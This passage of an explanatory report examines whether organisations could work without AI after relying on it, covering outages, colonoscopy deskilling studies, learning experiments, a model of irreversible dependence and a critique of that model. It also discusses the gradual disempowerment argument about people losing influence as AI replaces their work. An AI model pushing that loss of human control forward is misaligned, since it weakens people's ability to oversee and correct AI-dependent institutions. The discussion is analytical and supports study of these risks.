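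Only usage records or interviews could establish how many customers switched and how many did the work themselves. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that such evidence is scarce because attention fades once an organisation withdraws a system. For example, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down women's applications. Press reports described the bias in detail, but there is almost no public information about how the recruiters worked afterwards.

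### Switching to another AI and working without any

A company that can move its work to another AI model within a day is well protected against losing one supplier, but it may still be unable to do the work if all AI becomes unavailable. Switching models requires compatible software and a second contract, while working without AI requires enough skilled people.

| Event | What people lost | What they could still use |
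| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting firm, 2015 | A specialised program | Excel and the supplier's advice |
| Italian ban, 2023 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT through a VPN, and other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot |
| AI outages, 2025–2026 | One or more AI services, usually for hours | Probably other AI services |
| Microsoft outage, 2026 | Copilot, email and messaging | Other companies' AI |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic's two most advanced models | Its other models and its competitors' |
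| Defense Department phase-out | Claude | Other companies' AI, if the department buys it |

None of the five AI events in the table is a clear test of whether people can work without AI. Some users in each probably did work without it, but the evidence does not distinguish them from those who switched to another AI tool. The customer-support outages may be a better test, if the agents had no other assistant. The accounting firm had to work without its old automation, but that automation was not AI.

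The best direct test is small and artificial. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy AI users in South Korea to give up all AI chatbots and similar tools for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and an English teacher. Participants wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use AI, making 200 entries in all, and gave interviews afterwards.

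All ten got through the four days, but they worked more slowly than they had expected. They went back to ordinary search engines and found it tiring to think up the right keywords. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help, although two who did found it more useful than AI. Some worked overtime, accepted lower quality or put tasks off. One graduate student stopped polishing her English in messages to her professor. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

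The study probably makes working without AI look easier than it would be in a real withdrawal, because the participants had volunteered, knew how long it would last and could quit. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The junior developer said he could not "even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues did not measure anyone's output or skill, and they interpret the difficulties mainly as a sign that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that their abilities had declined.

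### Why short interruptions can miss a slow loss of skill

An outage shows how much less people produce without AI, but not how much they could produce before they started using it. Suppose two programmers each completed ten tasks a week before AI. With AI, one completes 15 and the other 17. During an outage, the first drops to eight and the second to ten. Both have lost seven tasks a week, but only the first has become worse at programming since adopting AI. An outage study that started after they adopted AI would find the same fall for both.

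A short interruption may also end before the missing skill matters, because people can postpone difficult work for a few days, as some of the diary writers did. If the accounting firm's program had been down for a week, the accountants could have waited, and they would probably have learned nothing about their own skills. Their mistake surfaced only after about a year without the program. A short interruption could instead overstate how much people depend on software, because they may lose time in the first days to reorganising their work.

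The Italian ban came too early to show much long-term loss, since nobody had used ChatGPT for more than about four months. Later outages are more promising because researchers could follow the same people through several of them over a few years and see whether their work without AI gets worse. A register like Wu's would make this easier. Researchers would still need to know who had switched to another AI and whether the work had become harder in the meantime. Controlled tests of unaided performance avoid both problems, because the researchers choose the task and can make sure nobody uses AI.

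## Endoscopists, students and programmers tested without AI

Hospitals routinely record how often each doctor finds growths in the bowel, so colonoscopy is one of the few skilled jobs in which researchers can compare *unaided performance*, how well a person does a task without the tool, before and after AI is introduced. A Polish study found that experienced doctors did worse without AI after they had begun using it than they had before, while a Norwegian trial found no clear change. Experiments on students and programmers test another danger, that people who learn a job with AI never learn to do it alone.

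### What AI does in a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the bowel wall on a screen. The doctor is looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They can be small or flat, and a single examination misses about a quarter of them, according to an estimate cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025).

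The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones.

Computer-aided detection analyses colonoscopy video in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still has to steer the camera, bring the whole bowel wall into view and decide whether the box is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that across 44 randomised trials, the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* states that no randomised trial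 has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system.

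Before AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. After it arrived, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4 per cent. If the underlying detection rate had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance about 9 times in 1,000.

It is less clear that the doctors had lost any skill, because they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to rule out ordinary drift, but it counts equally against rapid skill decay. Their explanation is that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when using AI. If inattention was the cause, it might wear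 off soon after a clinic removed the AI.

In a before-and-after study, a difference attributed to AI can also come from some other change. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

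The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of examinations that found one divided by the number that didn't) were 31% lower in the later period. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap because hurried examinations find less.

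Detection was also lower than expected on the days with AI. The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations using AI, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. In the randomised trials, AI raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to roughly 34 per cent. Either they had become less attentive even with AI on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A change in patients would explain the lower rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

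Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. A large American study makes it unlikely that this explains all of the measured benefit. The US Veterans Health Administration gave AI detection to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 without it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with AI and slipped from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Since the comparison facilities had not received the devices, using AI is unlikely to have made their doctors worse. But the study did not test how doctors with AI performed when it was off.

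In the Polish study, detection fell at all four clinics, which makes a purely local cause less likely. But it fell most at the clinic that had started highest, dropping about 12 points from 39.7 per cent, and a clinic's rate often falls anyway after an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, instead of simply getting worse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and not conclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and medical reasoning, reached a similar view of the study, which seems right.

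### Thirteen doctors in Norway

The Norwegian trial removed the AI completely, as would happen if a hospital lost its system. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

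The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, a growth of any type, that was 5 millimetres or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but they apparently neither learned anything lasting from it nor lost any ability. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 1.03, which is almost no change. The table misleadingly suggests that the doctors kept over half of the gain, because three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations each after giving up AI, and those three had found fewer polyps than the others from the start.

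The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have distrusted the system or found it annoying. Losing a tool has little effect on people who ignore it, so the results from these six doctors are weak evidence of what happens when people lose a tool they depend on.

### How far the two studies disagree

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
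| --- | --- | --- |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, as estimated by the doctor |
| When doctors worked without AI | On AI-free days, while still using AI on others | After giving up AI |
| Find rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.12 |

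A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For a group that began at 28.3 per cent, the Norwegian interval corresponds to a later rate of about 23 to 31 per cent. The trial therefore cannot rule out a fall of 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two intervals also overlap, so the Norwegian result, though reassuring, doesn't refute the Polish one. A true odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both studies and mean that doctors found something in about four fewer patients per hundred. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that, if the true effect were the same in both countries, estimates this far apart would occur by chance about 7 times in 100.

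Both results could also be accurate. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so its influence on their habits was probably stronger, and the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians' examinations after AI came, on average, about four months later than those with it. A lapse of a few weeks would hardly show in their average results, though it would matter to patients examined in those weeks. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres, which are presumably the easiest to miss.

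A third, longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), compared rooms with and without AI at one Japanese centre for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. However, the ordinary experience doctors gained over three years could have hidden a small loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that the team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners.

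The three studies suggest that months of part-time AI use are unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists, though they don't rule out a small or temporary one. Finding growths is also a small part of a colonoscopy, and these doctors kept doing the rest themselves. A later section discusses a model fitted to the Polish figures.

### School mathematics and a new programming library

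Nearly all of these doctors had learned to find growths before they used AI. Most of the experiments on people who are still learning give some of them AI while they practise, then test everyone without it.

In the best-known trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some classes practised with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in an ordinary chat window. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no AI. Fan (2026) summarises the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users scored 17 per cent lower than the third group on an exam without AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

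The 17 per cent loss could be due to chance, according to *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data. The trial gave AI to whole classes, and students in one class share a teacher, so the 44 classrooms provide less independent evidence than a thousand separate students would. Using methods suited to so few classrooms, the researchers estimated that ordinary GPT-4 changed exam marks by between −12 and +1.5 percentage points, a range that includes zero. The practice gains held up under the same methods.

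The evidence is firmer that much better practice scores did not lead to detectably better exam scores. Based on the reanalysis, the tutoring version is unlikely to have raised exam scores by more than about 3 percentage points. The students took the exam minutes after practising, so the trial did not measure what they remembered later.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. According to the software newsletter Engineer's Codex, 52 programmers took part, half with an AI assistant and half without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the other. If AI made no difference, a gap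 this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred trials. The AI group did not finish the programming task significantly faster.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer would most need to check an AI system's work or repair it during an outage. AI users had learned less by the time of the quiz, but it came straight after one short task, so it doesn't show whether they would still be behind after months in the job.

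### When AI helps people learn

Two other 2026 studies, both larger than Shen and Tamkin's, had opposite results. Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several trials with 1,222 people in total. According to Fan, AI improved their immediate results but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 34th percentile. The harm was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

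The other study, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) by Contractor and Reyes, tested 211 students under supervision. Students who could use AI while studying scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. However, students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated their scores. The gains came mainly from students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

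Fan's explanation for such conflicting results is that learning depends on who does the thinking. This fits most of the evidence, including a trial in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while AI assessed their attempts and guided them, and improved by almost one standard deviation. But in the trials by Liu and by Contractor and Reyes, participants chose how to use the AI, and stronger or keener learners may be more likely to ask for explanations. The school mathematics trial is better evidence because the researchers decided which classes got hints, though it did not establish that hints led to better exam results than solutions did.

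Observational studies have the same difficulty. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The AI may have held them back, or weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower progress for most users, but not for those linked to elite student competitions, where contestants must work without AI.

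People can also learn an AI system's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a medical training experiment in which the AI was usually right but consistently wrong about one type of case. Later, without AI, people who had trained with it got 26 per cent of those cases wrong, compared with 1 per cent for people who had trained without it. A hospital that replaced a faulty AI system with staff who had trained with it might therefore get the same errors from them, a human version of common-mode failure.

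### Why never-skilling threatens a fallback later

The Polish and Norwegian studies mostly tested for deskilling, while the learning experiments tested for something closer to never-skilling. For an institution, the two differ mainly in timing. Deskilling can weaken its ability to work without AI within months or years of adoption, whereas never-skilling has most of its effect later, as the staff who learned without AI retire.

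Suppose a hospital department has 20 endoscopists. One retires each year, and the replacement has always worked with AI. Suppose also that with AI everyone finds adenomas in 36 per cent of patients, but without it the older doctors would find them in 30 per cent and the newer ones in 20 per cent.

| Years after AI arrives | Doctors who trained without AI | Detection with AI | Detection without AI |
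| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 10 | 36% | 25% |
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 20% |

The department's ordinary records would show no change for 20 years. By then, the department would also have nobody left who could teach the older way of working, as experienced staff did in Irish hospitals in 2021. The doctors in the Polish study had almost 28 years' experience on average, so many of them will probably retire within the next 10 or 15 years.

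The figures in this example are invented, and the best direct evidence from colonoscopy suggests the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, over the first 1,000 examinations each performed without AI after qualifying. The AI-trained doctors had a detection rate of 35.5 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the others. They also spent slightly longer on each examination, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the frequent alerts during training.

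However, although the study included 6,000 patients, it compared only six doctors. They weren't randomly assigned to their training, and one or two unusually good doctors could account for the difference. The study does show that doctors who train with AI aren't necessarily helpless without it. A box on a screen shows a trainee what a growth looks like but leaves the trainee to do the rest of the examination, so it may work more like a hint than a solution. An AI system that writes a whole legal brief or computer program leaves a beginner much less to practise.

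Never-skilling could happen even if AI had no effect on how people learn. Fan cites early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior staff, and a firm that stopped hiring juniors would eventually run short of experts.

### Effects over years and the speed of recovery

The learning experiments are much shorter than a career. Among the trials Fan reviewed, the longest delay before an unaided test was apparently 45 days, in a study of 120 people by Barcaui (2025). People who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had used traditional methods. No experiment has followed beginners who use AI every day until they become the senior staff a fallback would depend on.

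Most of the AI in these studies was also less capable than current systems. The school mathematics trial used GPT-4, and the Polish and Norwegian doctors used systems that only marked possible growths. Current AI agents can often finish a programming task that would take a person a day, without help. People who delegate whole tasks may lose more skill than these studies found, or may lose different skills.

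Nobody has measured how quickly an AI user's skill returns with practice. The Norwegian trial came closest because it followed doctors after they stopped using AI, but it found no clear loss of skill, so it could not measure recovery. The accounting firm took about two years to relearn its work, but nobody measured skill there.

The Veterans Health Administration could carry out the missing study. It has about 155 endoscopy units and decided after its trial to buy AI detection for all its facilities. It could switch the AI off at randomly chosen units for a few months each year and record detection rates every week. Rates in the first weeks would show how much doctors had come to depend on AI, and later rates would show how fast they recovered. Repeating this for ten years, with separate results for doctors who trained before and after AI arrived, would help distinguish deskilling from never-skilling.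 The study would put some patients at risk, because doctors would probably miss some growths that the AI would have marked.

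## Whether dependence on AI can become irreversible

Most experiments on AI users lasted minutes or months, so they cannot show whether an institution could lose a skill for good. Park, Kim and Han (2026) used a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* to argue that it could. They claim that human skill collapses once AI is about 85 per cent as capable as people, and that the resulting dependence is almost impossible to reverse. But in their own equations, skill recovers fairly quickly once people stop delegating, which contradicts the second claim. The amount of work, the lack of any manual method and competition between institutions are probably bigger obstacles to working without AI again.

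### A model of skill and delegation

The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The first equation gives the rate at which capability changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which comes only from the tasks people still do themselves (1 − D). People learn faster if they already have some skill (H) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The speed of learning is α. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows people with no skill to start learning, for example through training. The second term is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

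The second equation gives the rate at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ is how strongly they respond to the gap. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of the social pressure to do what others do. The factors D and (1 − D) make delegation spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit.

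If people delegate everything, D is 1 and the learning term disappears. For someone who starts with full capability (H = 1), H is then e^(−βt) after time t. With β at 0.02 a week, H falls to e^(−0.24), or 0.79, after 12 weeks, a loss of 21 per cent. Park and colleagues chose β so that this loss would match the relative fall in the Polish colonoscopy study.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Which one a population reaches depends on where it starts. To look for a threshold, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90, and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. With other settings, the steepest drop came at a K between about 0.82 and 0.92.

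This threshold seems to depend heavily on the starting point. The simulated people began with an average capability of 0.8 and 10 per cent of their tasks delegated. When Park and colleagues instead started the equations at a capability of 0.95 with 2 per cent delegation, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1.

They estimated K by dividing AI scores on four professional and general-knowledge tests by those of human experts, capping each ratio at 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, just over the threshold. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 and had reached 1 on two of the tests. Once K reaches 1, full dependence is the only stable outcome in the model, so for current AI, whether people could recover after crossing the threshold matters more than exactly where it lies.

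### Recovery when delegation stops

Park and colleagues say that recovery from zero skill takes about 1/(αε), or 2,000 time units in their simulations. They conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

Setting D to zero in the first equation tests this. Forgetting stops, and capability grows at the rate α(H + ε)(1 − H). Solving for the time T that capability takes to climb from zero to one half gives:

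T = ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) ÷ (α(1 + ε))

With ε at 0.01, the logarithm is 4.62, so T, the time to recover to one half, is about 4.6/α. The simulations use an α of 0.05, which makes T about 92 time units, not 2,000.

The larger figure comes from assuming that people keep learning at their very slow initial rate. In the equation, the rate rises as skill grows and has nearly doubled by the time capability reaches 0.01. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 units, almost exactly what the equation gives for a start at 0.01 instead of zero. A much smaller ε would not support the claim either, because recovery would take only three times as long if ε were one in a million.

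The paper uses three values of α:

| α | Where Park and colleagues use it | Time to reach one half, from the equation | Time by their formula, 1/(αε) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | Fits to studies of doctors, pilots and others | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.05 | Simulations | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.013 | Fit to school test scores | 350 | 7,700 |

The units also differ, with sessions, weeks or months in the first row and apparently years in the last. The value in the last row cannot describe how fast people learn, even though, measured in years, it does seem to support a recovery lasting centuries. On the paper's scale, the average 15-year-old in 2003 had gone from nothing to a mathematical capability of 0.64 in about ten years of school. The same fit has a very slow rate of forgetting, so a decade of full delegation would reduce capability by only about 4 per cent.

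The other two values are assumptions. Nobody has measured α for a skill that people lost to AI, so the model cannot predict how many years a real recovery would take. The accounting firm needed about two years to relearn its work, and the United States needed eight to deliver a warhead with new Fogbank. Both still had people or records to start from. The model represents such help as ε and keeps it constant however long the skill has been gone, but in reality it can shrink as teachers retire and training programmes close.

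The model contains a trap, but it lasts mainly because people keep delegating to AI. People who cannot get the AI at all escape it. Suppose instead that people with almost no skill stop using AI for all but 1 per cent of their tasks, while an AI with a K of 0.9 remains available. With the paper's settings, delegation returns to half of tasks within about ten time units, long before skill could recover.

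Compulsory practice helps less than the paper's summary suggests. At a K of 0.9, simulated people who had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI ended with a capability of 0.305, compared with 0.159 for those with no required practice. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but these people still had less than a third of full skill. Requiring two-fifths of tasks to be done without AI raised capability only to 0.53.

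### How well the data fit

Park and colleagues estimated β from four studies, covering school mathematics, colonoscopy, spatial memory in GPS users, and airline pilots. They used one observed decline from each study to set one number, so the model was bound to fit. They acknowledge this and argue that the exercise is valuable because it uses the same equations for such different skills.

Some of the declines are also doubtful. The 17 per cent figure for students who practised with GPT-4 is a gap between two groups, not a loss of ability over time, and nobody had tested the pilots earlier in their careers. The Polish doctors still did about half their examinations without AI. If D is one half and α is 1, as in the paper's fits, the first equation predicts their skill would settle about 4 per cent below its starting level, not 21 per cent.

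The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using the share of people with internet access as the measure of delegation. The equation accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation with three fitted numbers. Two simpler models fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 fitted numbers, so the equation did better on a standard criterion that penalises extra fitted numbers (521, against 547 and 541, where lower is better).

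That comparison seems unfair to the simpler models. An equation for how scores change also needs a starting score for each country. Park and colleagues do not appear to have counted these 15 starting scores, although they counted the equivalent numbers in the rival models. Including them would add about 69 to the equation's score in the comparison and put it last.

Internet access is also a poor measure of how much pupils rely on machines for mathematics, and scores can fall for other reasons, such as new curricula. Park and colleagues point out that the decline began before Covid-19. But scores fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018 and by 17 in the next four, which included the school closures. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

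A better fit could not have confirmed the threshold either, because the threshold comes from the feedback between the two equations and the PISA test used only the first. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis". Even the evidence for the decay rates is weak. To test the claim about recovery, researchers would have to follow people for years after they gave up AI.

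### Too much work to take back

The model also leaves out an institution's staffing and workload, both of which can change a great deal after it adopts AI. Suppose an office has 100 people who each decide 10 cases a day, or 1,000 in total. It adopts AI, and some years later 20 people oversee a system that decides 5,000 cases a day. If the AI stops, those 20 can decide 200 cases a day by hand, or 4 per cent of the workload. If they have also lost a fifth of their skill, that might fall to 160 cases, or about 3 per cent, so lost skill accounts for little of the shortfall.

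Rehiring the other 80 people would bring the office back to only 1,000 cases a day. Deciding all 5,000 by hand would take 500 people, 25 times the current staff. If each experienced person could train four newcomers a year, the staff of 20 could grow to 100 after one year and 500 after two, but only if all the experienced staff taught instead of deciding cases.

The 4 per cent figure exaggerates the harm if much of the new work was optional. People do more of something when it takes less effort, and the office could perhaps return to the 1,000 cases it used to think worth deciding. That would be harder if others had come to rely on the larger number, for example if a government had given many more people the right to a decision because decisions took almost no effort.

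According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. By September, Claude's share was over 90 per cent, and the daily amount per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to a securities filing reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. If the engineers returned to their 2024 pace without AI, they would write about an eighth of the second-quarter volume, but only about 2 per cent of the third-quarter volume.

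Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks even that was somewhat too high. If the gain is at most fourfold, staff without AI would still produce at least a quarter of their current output.

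But the engineers would have to maintain all the code Claude had already written, much of which no person had worked through line by line. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Work that no person could do

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The difficulty was the amount of work, which enough people with enough time could have done.

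In *supersession*, by contrast, AI does work that no human could do before. One possible example comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, in which the model must speed up a program that trains a small AI system. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made it about 52 times as fast on average. Anthropic does not report how much a researcher could speed up the program given months, so the model may just be faster at work a human could also do.

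The effect of withdrawing an AI system depends on whether people need only its past results or need it to keep running. A program that AI has made faster stays fast without the AI. But suppose a hospital uses AI to adjust treatment every day for patients whom no doctor could previously keep alive. If the hospital loses the AI, more practice for its doctors or extra staff will not help these patients. Few people would accept letting them die on the grounds that the hospital is no worse off than before it had AI.

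When AI supersedes an older method, dependence can become irreversible even if nobody loses a skill, because AI raises the level of service people consider acceptable. For a hospital, the only protection is another system that can do the same work, such as a second supplier's model or a copy the hospital can run itself.

### Competition and the cost of withdrawing alone

Many institutions could in principle rebuild their manual methods but would lose too much by doing so alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes this point as part of a broader case about AI and society. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces that work, people could permanently lose influence over all three, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

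Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and may go out of business. Governments face the same pressure from other governments, especially in defence. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for work they expect AI to take over and firms stop paying for the training. The supply of skilled people can therefore shrink before AI is good enough to replace them.

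Suppose deciding a claim costs an insurer €2 with AI and €20 by hand. If only one insurer gave up AI, it would have to charge more than its competitors and would lose customers. If every insurer gave it up, prices would rise, but none would lose customers to the others. Insurers might all prefer to keep some manual capacity but be unable to afford it individually.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will remain willing to pass a law that binds every insurer, though such a law would seem to solve this problem. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens.

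The strongest reply comes from *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The post argues that because only a few states and companies lead in AI, few people would have to agree. These states and companies deal with each other repeatedly, which helps sustain cooperation, and governments can regulate companies. Because the process is gradual, people could watch it develop and respond with a better understanding than they have now, perhaps with help from truthful AI advisers. The author thinks competition is much more likely to concentrate power in a few hands than to disempower everyone, but concedes that the reply is much weaker if AI systems do not reliably do what people want.

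This reply works fairly well for withdrawal. Thousands of hospitals and insurers could not easily agree to give up AI, but they buy it from a few suppliers, which a government can control. When US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, no customer gained an advantage by keeping them. Competition between countries is harder to deal with, because rival governments would have to agree on how much each should give up and check that the others had done so.

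Jedlička (2026) adds in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include the pressures that speed AI up but leave out the people who would resist it. American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI, and the European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does. Countries that adopt AI slowly could help with recovery, since they would still have people who could teach the older methods. But resistance often fails. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 with little lasting effect. He also expects workers and firms that depend on AI to defend it.

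Widespread delegation to AI does not prove that people cannot go back to working without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who claims that dependence is permanent has to explain how these would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, but little evidence yet of how strong the pressures it describes are.

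The weakest part of the reply is the claim that a gradual process leaves time to respond. Waiting would improve the evidence, but meanwhile experienced staff would retire, fewer people would train to replace them, and the workload would keep growing. A government that waited ten years might still have the power to withdraw AI but have too few people to do the work without it.

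## Rules and proposals for keeping capacity without AI

A company that keeps its staff able to work without AI bears a cost that its rivals can avoid, so it might do this only if a rule requires all of them to. Britain and the European Union (EU) already require financial firms to prepare for losing the systems they rely on, including AI. Firms can often comply without employing anyone who could do the AI's work, but several proposals from 2026 would require more.

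### How long a bank's service may be down

The Bank of England's *Operational Resilience* describes three main duties for British financial firms. They must identify their *important business services*, taking into account the harm a disruption could do to others. They must set an *impact tolerance* for each service, which is the most disruption they will allow, and be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms* explains that regulators expect a firm to tell them if it fails to do so.

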